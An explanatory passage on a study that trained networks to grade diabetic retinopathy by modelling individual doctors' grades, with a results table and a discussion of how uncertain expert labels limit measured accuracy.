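In their main experiment, Guan and colleagues studied retinal photographs that doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Doctors graded 126,522 training images on a five-point severity scale. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded an image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time.

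The doctors agreed with themselves more often than with each other, which would not be expected if they were equally skilled and made every error independently at random. The gap suggests that part of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between doctors, which a network can learn. The standard approach trained the network to predict the average opinion on each image. Guan and colleagues instead gave the network a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images, and one more for all the others. For a new image, the network predicted each doctor's grade and combined the predictions.

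| Method | Error on the five grades |
|---|---|
| Predict the average opinion | 23.83% |
| Predict each doctor, then average | 21.86% |
| Predict each doctor, with a learned weight for each | 20.58% |
| Predict each doctor, with weights that also depend on the image | 20.63% |
| Predict each doctor, with a transition matrix for errors | 22.76% |

Guan and colleagues removed about a seventh of the errors by modelling the doctors and weighting them. Adding a transition matrix made the results worse than simply averaging the modelled doctors. They suspected that the matrix was sensitive to differences in grade frequency between the training and test images. They had also estimated the matrix by treating the average opinion as the truth, so it couldn't reveal a mistake that most doctors shared.

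### When the true labels are uncertain

If every retina has one correct grade, at least one doctor is wrong whenever two disagree. Doctors disagreed in 44.6% of comparisons, so on average at least 22.3% of all the grades compared were wrong. The true error rate could be higher, because doctors with the same training may all make the same mistake and agree on a wrong grade.

Guan and colleagues therefore tested their networks on 3,547 images graded by three retina specialists, who discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. This is a much better reference than one doctor's opinion, but the specialists can still be wrong. If their consensus is wrong on some share of the images, a network's true accuracy can differ from its measured accuracy by up to that share. The 3.25-point improvement from modelling the doctors could disappear if the consensus were wrong on 1.6% of the images,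 but only if the new network repeated all of those mistakes and the old one graded all of those images correctly.

Data of this kind can show which of two methods agrees better with careful experts. Showing that a method has found the correct grade where the experts are wrong would take evidence from outside the labels, such as a later examination of the same patient.
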